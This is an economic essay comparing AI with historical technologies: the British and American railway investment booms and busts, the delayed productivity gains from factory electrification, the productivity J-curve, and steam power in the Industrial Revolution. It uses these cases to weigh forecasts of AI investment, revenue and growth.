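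The first American railways opened around 1830, so the estimates for 1890 cover about sixty years of building. Averaged over those years, the railways contributed roughly 0.05 percentage points a year on Fogel's figure and 0.45 on Hornbeck and Rotemberg's largest. Acemoglu's estimate for AI, 0.66% over ten years, is about 0.07 points a year. Someone who says AI will be like the railways could therefore be agreeing with Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics about AI's effect on growth, or predicting an effect several times larger.

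To turn the phrase into a forecast, the speaker has to choose a figure and defend the assumption behind it. Fogel's figure fits if AI mainly does existing work more cheaply and the next best way of doing that work is nearly as good, as canals were for much of the grain trade. The larger figures fit only if AI greatly expands other activity that is worth more than it costs. A forecaster who expects this should be able to say which industries would expand and where they would find the workers and materials. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's account of the railways, much of the answer was immigration.

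## The railway investment booms and spending on AI

Most of the benefit of a railway went to people other than its shareholders, so it could enrich a country and still ruin the people who paid for it. Writers who compare AI with the railways often have this in mind. Many start from the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, when investors lost heavily on lines, some of which still carry trains.

### The British Railway Mania

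Britain's first railways faced no competition and made near-monopoly profits. Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, writes in his half of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) that in the mid-1840s the Bank of England cut its lending rate to a record low, and promoters founded hundreds of railway companies. Each line needed an Act of Parliament, but nobody planned the network as a whole. Hackaday (2026) adds that members of Parliament could invest in the companies whose bills they promoted.

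Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new line. Companies built only about two-thirds of it, but the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income.

Buyers of new shares paid only a tenth of the price at first and owed the rest as construction went on. Suppose an investor had paid £5 towards a £50 share and still owed £45. If the market value of the finished railway rose 10%, to £55 a share, the investor's stake doubled to £10. If it fell 10%, to £45, the stake was worth nothing, and the company could still demand the remaining £45.

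Chancellor puts the fall in railway shares at more than 65% in the second half of the 1840s. Deutsche Bank puts it at 51%, according to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), and blames demands that shareholders pay the rest of what they owed on their shares. The two figures presumably come from different indices or dates. After the crash, it emerged that George Hudson, head of the largest railway company, had been recording running costs as investment and paying dividends out of capital.

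### Did investors ignore the evidence?

One observer at the time calculated that, for the new lines to earn the 10% return investors expected, the industry's revenue and passenger numbers would have to rise at least fivefold in five years, or by 38% a year, from a base of 34 million passengers. Odlyzko thinks this alone should have alarmed people, but that the collective psychology of the mania deluded them and the immediate problem of paying for construction distracted them.

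The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner argue that naive investors did not drive the mania. They contend that many buyers were wealthy people with business experience, and that share prices at the peak were roughly in line with the dividends railways were then paying. On this account, investors made a reasonable judgment from current profits and lost money when profits fell.

The two sides are partly describing different evidence. Dividends in 1845 came from lines that had opened before most of the competition, while the fivefold calculation covered all the new lines together. A careful buyer could have studied the dividends without ever thinking about the combined total. Investors had also seen sceptics proved wrong, because railways had kept spreading even after shares halved following a smaller boom in 1836–37. If other companies paid dividends as Hudson's did, even an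 expert would have overvalued the shares.

Investors can overbuild without being foolish. By the end of the railway mania, there were three lines between London and Peterborough and three between Leeds and Manchester. Each company could have expected a profit if its rivals stayed out.

It is also easier to pick out the right warning after a crash than before one, which weakens Odlyzko's case somewhat. But he made a similar calculation about the internet without hindsight. Around 2000, telecoms companies justified laying huge amounts of fibre-optic cable by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs observed at the time that it was doubling only once a year. The companies laid the cable anyway, and the unused capacity lingered for years. People usually underestimate exponential growth, but here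 investors greatly overestimated it, and a simple measurement would have corrected the error.

### The American boom that ended in 1873

American railways relied more on debt. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) explains that companies borrowed heavily to build new lines until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many railways then went bankrupt and brought down one of the largest banks in New York, which set off the financial panic of 1873. Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, notes that a second bust followed in 1893 and that railways transformed the American economy, "just not fast enough to save the early investors". The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed said in WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) that the parallels with AI make him nervous.

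Debt makes a bust more dangerous to people who didn't invest. Shareholders lose money when a company disappoints, but if a company can't repay its loans, its lenders may fail too and stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with railways.

### The same argument about AI

As an argument about AI, the railway analogy has three steps:

1. A transformative technology needs expensive infrastructure, and investors pay for more of it than customers will soon use.
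2. Revenue disappoints, so investors lose money.
3. The infrastructure survives, and society has the use of it.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet* cites the consultancy PwC as saying that such sums far exceed those of the railway boom, even after adjusting for inflation.

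But economies have also grown. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects American AI investment to average 3.2% of the country's output a year from 2025 to 2032. That is less than half the 7% that Odlyzko estimates for Britain at the peak of the Railway Mania, although the AI figure is an average over eight years. By this measure, the AI boom is very large but smaller than the Railway Mania.

Whether spending on AI is too high depends on demand. Chancellor thinks the large technology companies will overbuild because each fears that a rival will win if it holds back. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the risk of investing too little is dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Even if he is right about Google, the same reasoning could lead the industry as a whole to build too much, as railway companies did between Leeds and Manchester.

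Unlike the railway companies, AI's builders have other businesses to fall back on. Google, for example, can pay for data centres out of its advertising revenue. But the builders are also borrowing more. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), while the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent over $515 billion on buildings and equipment. The bond figure excludes other borrowing, such as the financing for a $30 billion Meta data centre, which Chancellor says a separate legal entity raised off Meta's balance sheet. Bank of America expects the largest builders to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in. AI is therefore becoming more like the American railways of the 1870s, though its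 strongest companies are still much safer borrowers.

### Revenue

According to Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, AI companies have so far not built ahead of demand, unlike many builders in past booms. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. The position looked much worse in September 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on a blog post that put AI revenue at about $20 billion a year, against the $160 billion needed just to cover depreciation. The two estimates probably count revenue differently, but customers seem to have started paying sooner than the pessimists expected.

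Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to build over the next two years. The railways of 1845 needed growth of 38% a year, but for five years rather than two, and AI companies can still cancel some of their orders for chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American AI industry would need revenue of $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn 10% on its investment. A 10% return on the $9 trillion he expects companies to invest is $0.9 trillion, so most of the rest would presumably go on running costs and on replacing old equipment.

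Revenue can also look healthier than it is. If an investor gives an AI company money and the company spends it on computing, the data centre's owner records a sale that no ordinary customer has paid for. More than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited in Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* Whether 143% is reassuring depends on how much of the revenue began as investors' money.

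### Do investors always lose?

Evidence from longer periods weakens the second step of the analogy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of a UBS report, American railway shares have outperformed the country's stock market since 1900, even though railways shrank from 63% of that market to 1%. Both can be true because a sector's share of the market falls whenever companies in new industries join it, while the older companies may go on paying good dividends.

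However, these figures start in 1900, after the busts of 1873 and 1893, so they leave out the people who paid for much of the early construction. The starting date also matters for technology shares. They returned 14.1% a year over the last 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the whole American market, but someone who bought the Nasdaq index at its peak in 2000 saw it fall by 78% and then waited 14 years for a new high, as Fat Tail Daily's *A trickle of disappointing profits* (2026) points out. The evidence is therefore stronger that investors lose when they buy near the peak than that they lose in general, and nobody can be sure where the peak is until later.

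### What would survive an AI bust

Modern trains still run on some of the main lines built in the 1840s. According to Hackaday, this is where the analogy with AI fails, because a data centre is full of computers with a short useful life.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because track wears out too. Cheap steel later allowed railways to replace their brittle iron rails. The routes lasted, with their land, cuttings, tunnels and bridges. But in the 1960s Britain closed a large part of its network, including many lines that duplicated others or could never have made a profit.

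For AI, the closest equivalent to a railway route is the data center site, with its building, cooling and grid connection. The chips are more like rails that become obsolete within a few years. Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, and Chancellor notes that Google and Microsoft lengthened that period from 3 years in 2020 to 6 in 2025, while Meta went from 3 to 5.5. He argues that rapid progress in chips should have shortened it. The longer schedules could still be right if customers keep renting old chips for simpler work.

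An imaginary data centre costs $100 million, of which $60 million goes on servers and $40 million on a building and power connection that last 30 years.

| Life of the servers | Yearly cost of wear | Value left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $11.3 million | $32 million |
| 3 years | $21.3 million | $32 million |

Shortening the servers' life from six years to three nearly doubles their yearly cost. If Warren and Gildea had assumed six years, and if wear were the only cost, a three-year life would cut their 143% to 76%. Electricity and staff cost the same either way, so the real drop would be smaller, but it could still turn a surplus into a loss.

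The last column shows what society might keep. After six years the servers are worth nothing on either assumption, and about a third of the original investment remains. Even that third has value only if someone wants computing or a large supply of power at that location. An AI bust would also leave behind trained models and people who know how to build them, which have no close equivalent in a railway. But if the chips sat idle for several years after a crash, most of the money spent on them would be lost, whereas an idle railway cutting loses little of its value.

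### How often such booms end in a bust

A forecaster can't estimate how likely a bust is from a single mania. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical build-out. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, and in the busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

Deutsche Bank's study is smaller. It follows the shares of companies connected with 19 technologies, from the railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. Of the 18 other than AI, Teleborsa reports, 8 had a "shakeout", which the bank defines as a steep fall in share prices together with companies leaving the industry. The falls from peak varied a great deal:

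| Technology | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|
| Radio, after 1929 | 97% |
| Internet, after 2000 | 92% |
| Piston aircraft | 90% |
| Mobile telephony | 66% |
| British railways, after 1845 | 51% |
| Smartphones | 23% |
| Personal computers | 12% |

Much of the gap between Gildea's 75% and the bank's 44% probably comes from definitions. Gildea counts only booms that involved heavy construction, while the bank includes technologies such as smartphones and requires companies to disappear. The bank's figure also rests on only 18 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 69%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval treats the cases as independent and a single crash such as 1929 can bring down several industries at once.

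The choice of cases matters as much as their number. A rise in share prices that ends in a crash is easily recognised later as a boom, while one that levels off may look like ordinary growth and be left out of the sample. This would make busts seem more common than they are. Dates pose a similar problem, because the starting point is much clearer in retrospect. Deutsche Bank measures from a technology's "take-off", which it defines as the point where the market notices a possible commercial turning point, according to newmoney's *Τι υποδεικνύουν τα ιστορικά δεδομένα των αγορών*.

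The bank also lists five warning signs that came before past peaks, such as share prices doubling within 24 months, and finds three of them present for AI. It says the signs indicate vulnerability but can't predict when a fall will come, since nearly all the shakeouts also needed a trigger such as a recession or a credit squeeze. With so few cases, though, it is easy to find five conditions that fit the past, and they can be tested only on future booms.

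How the bank's results apply to AI also depends on what kind of technology it is. Shares in the older physical technologies underperformed the market in their first decade. Shares in seven computing technologies beat the market by 10–28% in each of the first five years, then lost half of that gain by year ten. AI is a computing technology but needs construction on the scale of the railways, so it could belong to either group.

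The people who produce these figures have commercial interests in the subject. Gildea's full study appeared in a paid investment service on AI, and Deutsche Bank sells advice and finance to investors and companies. Grantham co-founded an asset manager, GMO, and has just published a book, *The Making of a Permabear*. A striking base rate attracts clients. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders would need the full list of cases to check them.

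### Perez's scheme

The economist Carlota Perez offers an explanation of why busts recur. HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises her scheme, in which each technological revolution has two periods. During installation, speculators pay for new infrastructure, often until a spectacular crash. During deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy. Burnett writes in *Understanding Technological Revolutions* that Perez expects this structure to repeat because financiers chase novelty while institutions take decades to adapt. Burnett stresses that Perez doesn't expect the cycles to be equally long or to have fixed outcomes.

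If AI follows the scheme, a crash might come before the largest benefits. The scheme gives a reason for this order, which a base rate alone does not. But Perez built it from only five technological revolutions since the 1770s, and she already knew how each had gone. Even if all five fit, a 95% confidence interval for how often the pattern holds would run from 48% to 100%.

Applying the scheme also takes some judgment. Britain's crash of the 1840s came before railways had spread through the economy, which fits the scheme. The American crash of 1873 came a quarter of a century later, and someone using the scheme has to treat it as part of a separate installation in another country or as a different kind of crisis. AI is just as hard to place because the scheme, like the hype cycle, can accommodate either of two histories. A crash and a long deployment may lie ahead if AI begins a new revolution,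 but if it is a late stage of the computer revolution, the relevant crash may have been the one in 2000.

### A crash and a transformation are separate questions

Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, observes that enthusiasts in the 1840s were right about the railways' potential, but that companies that transform an economy don't necessarily profit from it. One reason is competition, since three railways between the same two cities can push fares so low that their shareholders earn almost nothing.

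EconoFact describes two kinds of bust that can't be distinguished by share prices alone. In one, the technology adds less to productivity than people expected, at least for some years. In the other, the technology works and its users benefit, but its makers can't turn those benefits into enough profit, so unlike the first kind, this bust isn't evidence about the technology.

A crash should therefore change a forecaster's view of AI's effects only slightly. Suppose she thinks AI has a 60% chance of transforming the economy. She puts the chance of a crash at 70% if AI will transform the economy and 90% if it won't. After a crash, her estimate that AI will transform the economy should fall to 54%. If she considered a crash equally likely either way, her estimate shouldn't change. A crash could still delay AI's effects, because companies that can't raise money build less.

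NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) reported in November that the average company focused purely on AI had lost 53% of its share value. The columnist expects the companies that make AI to become utilities, as railways did, and the largest gains to go to firms that use AI well.

Other commentators treat the two questions as one. On the optimistic side, Mint's *What if the AI stock market blows up?* quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who said AI's leaders are "in a race to create a Digital God". According to the article, such a belief would justify any amount of spending. But even that invention might not repay its funders if several companies built it and competed on price.

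A pessimistic version appeared in Fat Tail Daily, an investment newsletter. *Vanishing Midnight Visions* (2026) compares AI to the dot-com bubble and adds that economic growth fell after 2000, as though the crash and the slower growth both showed that the internet had disappointed. But growth might have been even slower without the internet. A day earlier, the same newsletter had separated the technology's success from its investors' returns, calling the internet a great success even though its investors lost 14 years.

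JP Morgan made a subtler version of this mistake when it estimated that American productivity would have to grow by 3–5% a year for ten years to justify the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. It compared this with a forecast of 1.75%. Productivity could boom while cheaper rivals took Nvidia's customers, or it could barely change while companies kept buying Nvidia's chips for fear of falling behind.

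## Electrification and the delay before productivity rose

A technology can work well for decades before it visibly raises productivity. American factories began to use electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until after 1919. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to this delay. Whether AI will have a similar delay depends on what caused the one with electricity.

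### From shafts to motors

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor.

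At first, factory owners simply replaced the engine with an electric motor. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The current came from a dam upriver, so the mill no longer needed its own engine to drive the looms, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some owners adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 such motors. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept running, and factories typically saved 20–25% of their coal. But fuel for power was about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

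The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and move heavy parts by crane. Roofs no longer had to support the shafts, so buildings could be lighter. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now have a single storey, with materials moving through them in a line.

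In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker reported that driving machinery with electric motors often gave factories 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workforce. He was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, and the factories that adopted motors first may have had the most to gain. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

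Even so, unit drive took decades to spread. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Cheap electricity wasn't widely available until the utilities grew. Factories bought the current for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

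### The timing of the surge

Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing, with both productivity measures set at 100 in 1879:

| Year | Electric share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Half of the work of driving machinery shifted to electricity between 1899 and 1919, yet output per hour rose by only 28% in those twenty years, then by 72% in the next ten. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

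Part of the delay is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that electric factories have costs a fraction *g* below those of other factories, and that a share *s* of factories is electric. If the other factories' costs are 1, the average cost is 1 − *gs*, and productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{g}{1-gs}\times\frac{ds}{dt}$$

A share that follows a symmetrical S-curve rises fastest at 50%. The first factor keeps growing with *s*, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at a share of 54% if *g* is 0.3. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) makes the same general point, that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes 50%.

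But this arithmetic can't explain the surge. The electric share rose by 28 points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s, so a cost saving of 30% should have raised productivity by about 10% in each decade. The growth rates that David and Wright report, 0.2% and 5.3% a year, compound to about 2% in the 1910s and 68% in the 1920s.

The way factories used their motors explains some of the difference. A motor that turns an old line shaft counts the same toward the electric share as one built into a lathe, and unit drive became the usual arrangement only around the 1920s. Nobody collected comprehensive data on its adoption, so Devine inferred the date from engineers' debates, the design of machines and the growth of the utilities. But even a 30% gain in every factory during the 1920s would be less than half of the 68%. New plants designed around unit drive may have gained more than the ones Crocker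 described, but other changes probably contributed too.

### Wages, utilities and schools

David and Wright give the rising cost of labour as much attention as electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe. The First World War stopped this, and new laws then kept the numbers low. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, and employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer.

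In the 1920s, the industries where output per worker grew fastest also tended to have the fastest growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had merely replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. For example, a stoppage did more damage in a plant where work flowed continuously, so reliable employees were more valuable there.

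Politics affected the price of electricity. When state governments took over regulating utilities from towns, companies could link local suppliers into regional networks with large power stations. According to David, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

Schools also mattered because more young Americans were finishing high school. Employers valued these graduates more for their ability to follow instructions and adapt to changing routines than for any technical knowledge.

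Other countries adopted the same motors with different results. David and Wright report these growth rates for total factor productivity in manufacturing:

| Country | Before | During the surge | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | Just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (before 1914) | 1.9% (1924–37) | |

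By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electricity about as much as American ones. Output per unit of capital rose in every group of British manufacturing industries, as expected if electrification was saving capital, but the overall gain was much smaller than in America. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of expensive labour, and that Britain's apprenticeships were declining without new training to replace them. Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison can't show how much each factor mattered.

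Japan's surge was less abrupt because many small workshops there went straight from hand work to machines with small electric motors, without ever using steam. Over about three decades, Japanese manufacturing productivity grew 2.9% a year, slightly faster than the American rate of 2.5%. Another set of estimates shows Japanese growth slowing in the 1920s, so even this pattern is uncertain.

The long delay and sudden rise in productivity may therefore be partly peculiar to the United States. David and Wright think the First World War may have delayed investment in new factories, which would have made growth unusually low in the 1910s and left more catching up for the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou, two Cambridge economists, use the spread of electricity to challenge the idea that a general-purpose technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity growth. American growth did fall after 1929,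 though those years include the Great Depression.

### Computers and dynamos

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the history of electrification to explain this puzzle. In an earlier and longer version, *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David wrote that people in 1900 might well have made the same remark about dynamos, which generate electricity.

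The adoption of office computers closely resembled electrification in some ways. Firms could have reorganised their work around personal computers, but they tended to start with whatever was easiest. Many employees used the computers as terminals for an older mainframe, just as factories had attached motors to old shafts. Owning a computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because people needed time to learn new software and solve the problems it created.

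The share of factory power that came from motors driving machines on the factory floor grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and by David's estimate, computers' share of the services of all business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He warns that such close matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of an identical cause.

David and Wright think it was reasonable to say around 1990 that people had given up on computers too soon, since electricity had also taken a long time to raise productivity. But they deny that this history shows a surge must follow, or that it can be used to predict how fast computers will spread. Both depend on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

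The length of electricity's delay depends on the starting date. The productivity surge began in 1919, which was 36 years after the first factory motor in 1883. It was 20 years after 1899, when motors drove almost 5% of machinery, and 5 years after 1914, around the time the price of electricity began to fall sharply. Adding these delays to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, would put the start of AI's surge in 2058, 2042 or 2027.

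### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also make a delay look worse than it is. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips when firms adopt a general-purpose technology and later rises above its starting level. Firms have to invest in redesigning their work and training their staff. Statisticians count the wages for this as a cost, but mostly don't count the improved organisation as output.

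A hypothetical firm uses $100 million of labour and equipment a year and sells $100 million of goods. For two years it diverts a tenth of these resources to redesigning its work around AI. Each dollar spent on the redesign then brings in 20 cents a year, a return assumed to be just enough to make the investment worthwhile.

| Year | Spent on redesign | Sales | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
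|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $90 million | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $10 million | $92 million | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | $104 million | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In the second year, a full account would add the $10 million redesign to output and the $2 million return on the first year's redesign to inputs. Productivity would be (92 + 10) / (100 + 2), or 1. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% and ends up 4% above where it began, although the firm's efficiency never changes. If the redesign earned more than 20%, true productivity would rise as well.

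David had already argued in 2000 that unmeasured investment of this kind was reducing the measured productivity gains from computers. He noted that it distorts measured growth only when it changes relative to ordinary output. If the firm above had always spent a tenth of its resources on redesign, its measured productivity would be too low every year but wouldn't dip.

But a dip is weak evidence that a rise will follow. If the redesign had failed completely, the firm's sales would have been $90 million, $90 million and then $100 million. An observer could hardly tell the failure from the success in the first two years. Investors might be able to. Some researchers have found that firms that use computers heavily have high share prices relative to their measured assets, perhaps because they also own valuable unmeasured assets. But share prices are a less useful test for AI while an investment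 boom may be inflating them.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The fullest case for expecting a long delay with AI comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. Their case for gradual effects, combined with the history of electrification, rests on four premises:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, and not when a model first becomes capable of something.
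2. The largest gains come only after firms reorganise their work.
3. People and institutions reorganise slowly, even when the technology is good.
4. AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies closely enough that it won't escape these limits.

The premise that use matters more than capability is hard to dispute. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products built on it, their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. He also stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

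Electrification supports the premise that productivity gains depend on reorganisation, because replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little until factories changed their layout. It gives more qualified support to the premise that reorganisation is slow, because much of the delay came from expensive power and from buildings and machines that owners didn't want to replace. As with any historical analogy, one test of the comparison with AI is whether the same causes apply.

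One objection is that AI needs no such replacement, because it runs on computers and phones people already own. This removes much of the delay that electricity faced, but an insurance company, for example, may still have to change its approval rules and retrain its staff. The history of the personal computer suggests that these changes can take years even when the equipment is cheap.

AI also improves much faster than motors did. Critics raised the same point about computers, and David replied that the pace of change depends on how easily firms can alter everything around the new technology. Rapid improvement can even slow those changes, since employees have to keep learning new tools before they can settle into a routine. His reply is weaker for AI than for computers, because a better AI model, unlike a better motor, might reduce how much a firm has to change around it. If the model can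 read the old forms and operate the old software, the firm may get much of the benefit without redesigning either.

AI might also help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records, or by teaching employees to use it. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's own progress shows that something like this can happen, but a company that builds AI is an unusually willing and skilled user. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered manufacturers similar help with electricity, lending them motors, installing them free of charge and providing engineers to advise on their use. This probably brought in customers sooner, especially firms that were building new plants, but owners of working factories were still reluctant to scrap them. AI could do more than those engineers if it is cheap enough for every small firm, but a bank would still have to approve any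 change to how it makes loans.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, instead disputes the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation could still be of an entirely different kind from earlier ones. This is a fair objection to calling AI "normal" and to assuming that its effects will stay within historical limits once they arrive, but a weak objection to expecting a delay before they do.

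The same reply accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of choosing measures that make diffusion look slow. The choice of measure does matter. If 40% of workers used AI, but each for only 5% of their working time, AI would have reached 40% of workers but only 2% of working hours. The first figure is better for judging how easily people can start using AI, and the second is better for estimating its effect on output.

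### Adoption and output in 2026

Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT every week, less than four years after its release. Electric motors spread through factories far more slowly. ChatGPT's faster spread supports the objection that AI needs little new equipment, but it is not evidence of whether firms must reorganise, because a person can ask a chatbot for help with a letter without changing anything else about their job.

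Adoption by firms looks slower. Most American firms still don't report using AI in the Census Bureau's surveys, which suggests that many haven't reached even the early stages. But a firm may answer no while its employees use chatbots on their own initiative, and a firm that answers yes may have changed very little. Similarly, a survey in 1895 would have counted the Taftville mill as a user of electricity. Electric motors came to drive more than half of all machinery in American manufacturing during a decade when total factor productivity barely grew, so a rise in the Census figure to 50% wouldn't show that the largest gains were close.

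Studies of software development come closer to testing whether the largest gains require reorganisation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased the number of software releases, as did He and colleagues. Programmers adopted AI early and need little new equipment, so neither slow adoption nor the cost of machinery explains the gap well.

Suppose, for example, that a software release takes a team 100 days, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing the code three times as fast, the release takes 80 days, and the team can put out 25% more releases a year. To do much better, the team would have to change how it spends the other 70 days. Similarly, during electrification, a faster motor didn't help a factory much while materials still moved through it in the old order.

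But the gap may have other explanations. Some of the additional code may be of little use, in which case it will bring no delayed gain. Teams may also be putting more into each release, so counting releases would understate their output. If reorganisation is the obstacle, the gap should be much smaller in teams that have redesigned reviewing and testing around AI than in teams that have only given their programmers a new tool.

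## The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI

Forecasters draw three predictions about AI from the Industrial Revolution, Britain's economic development between about the 1760s and the 1830s. Some expect AI's gains to come slowly, because steam's did. Others expect workers to wait decades for their share of the gains. A third group expects the economy's growth rate to rise permanently, as it did in the nineteenth century. All three predictions could come true, but each relies on a different part of the history, and historians know some parts much better than others.

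### Slow gains from steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) calculated how much steam then added each year to the growth of British output per worker. He counted both the growth of steam capital per worker, weighted by the share of national income earned from that capital, and the fall in the cost of steam power. He measured the fall in cost with social savings, as Fogel had for American railways. For example, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, at constant prices. Multiplying the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives a saving equal to 1.84% of output, or about 0.05% a year over the forty years.

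| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed little to productivity growth before 1830 because Britain had few engines. Even in 1830, they supplied no more power than water wheels and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Steam power per worker was growing by 3.9% a year, but engine owners earned only 0.4% of national income, so this growth added 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year.

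Steam engines spread slowly because they were expensive to run. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's low-pressure engines burned two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early, but these didn't pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. In 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

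Crafts estimates that Watt's steam engine took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, twice as long as electricity took in America. Information technology raised productivity much sooner. In the American figures he reports, computers, software and telecoms equipment added 0.68 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Part of this lead over steam comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Without the adjustment, the earliest figure would be about 0.5, still higher than steam's largest contribution. Crafts suggests that the more puzzling question may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

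Steam is therefore weak evidence that AI must take most of a century. One cause of steam's delay, the cost of running an engine, hardly applies to AI. The real cost of a horsepower fell by about half between 1870 and 1910, whereas researchers estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. But steam was also delayed because it was useful in only a few industries for a long time, and the same might be true of AI. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which is between what steam contributed before 1830 and what it contributed afterward.

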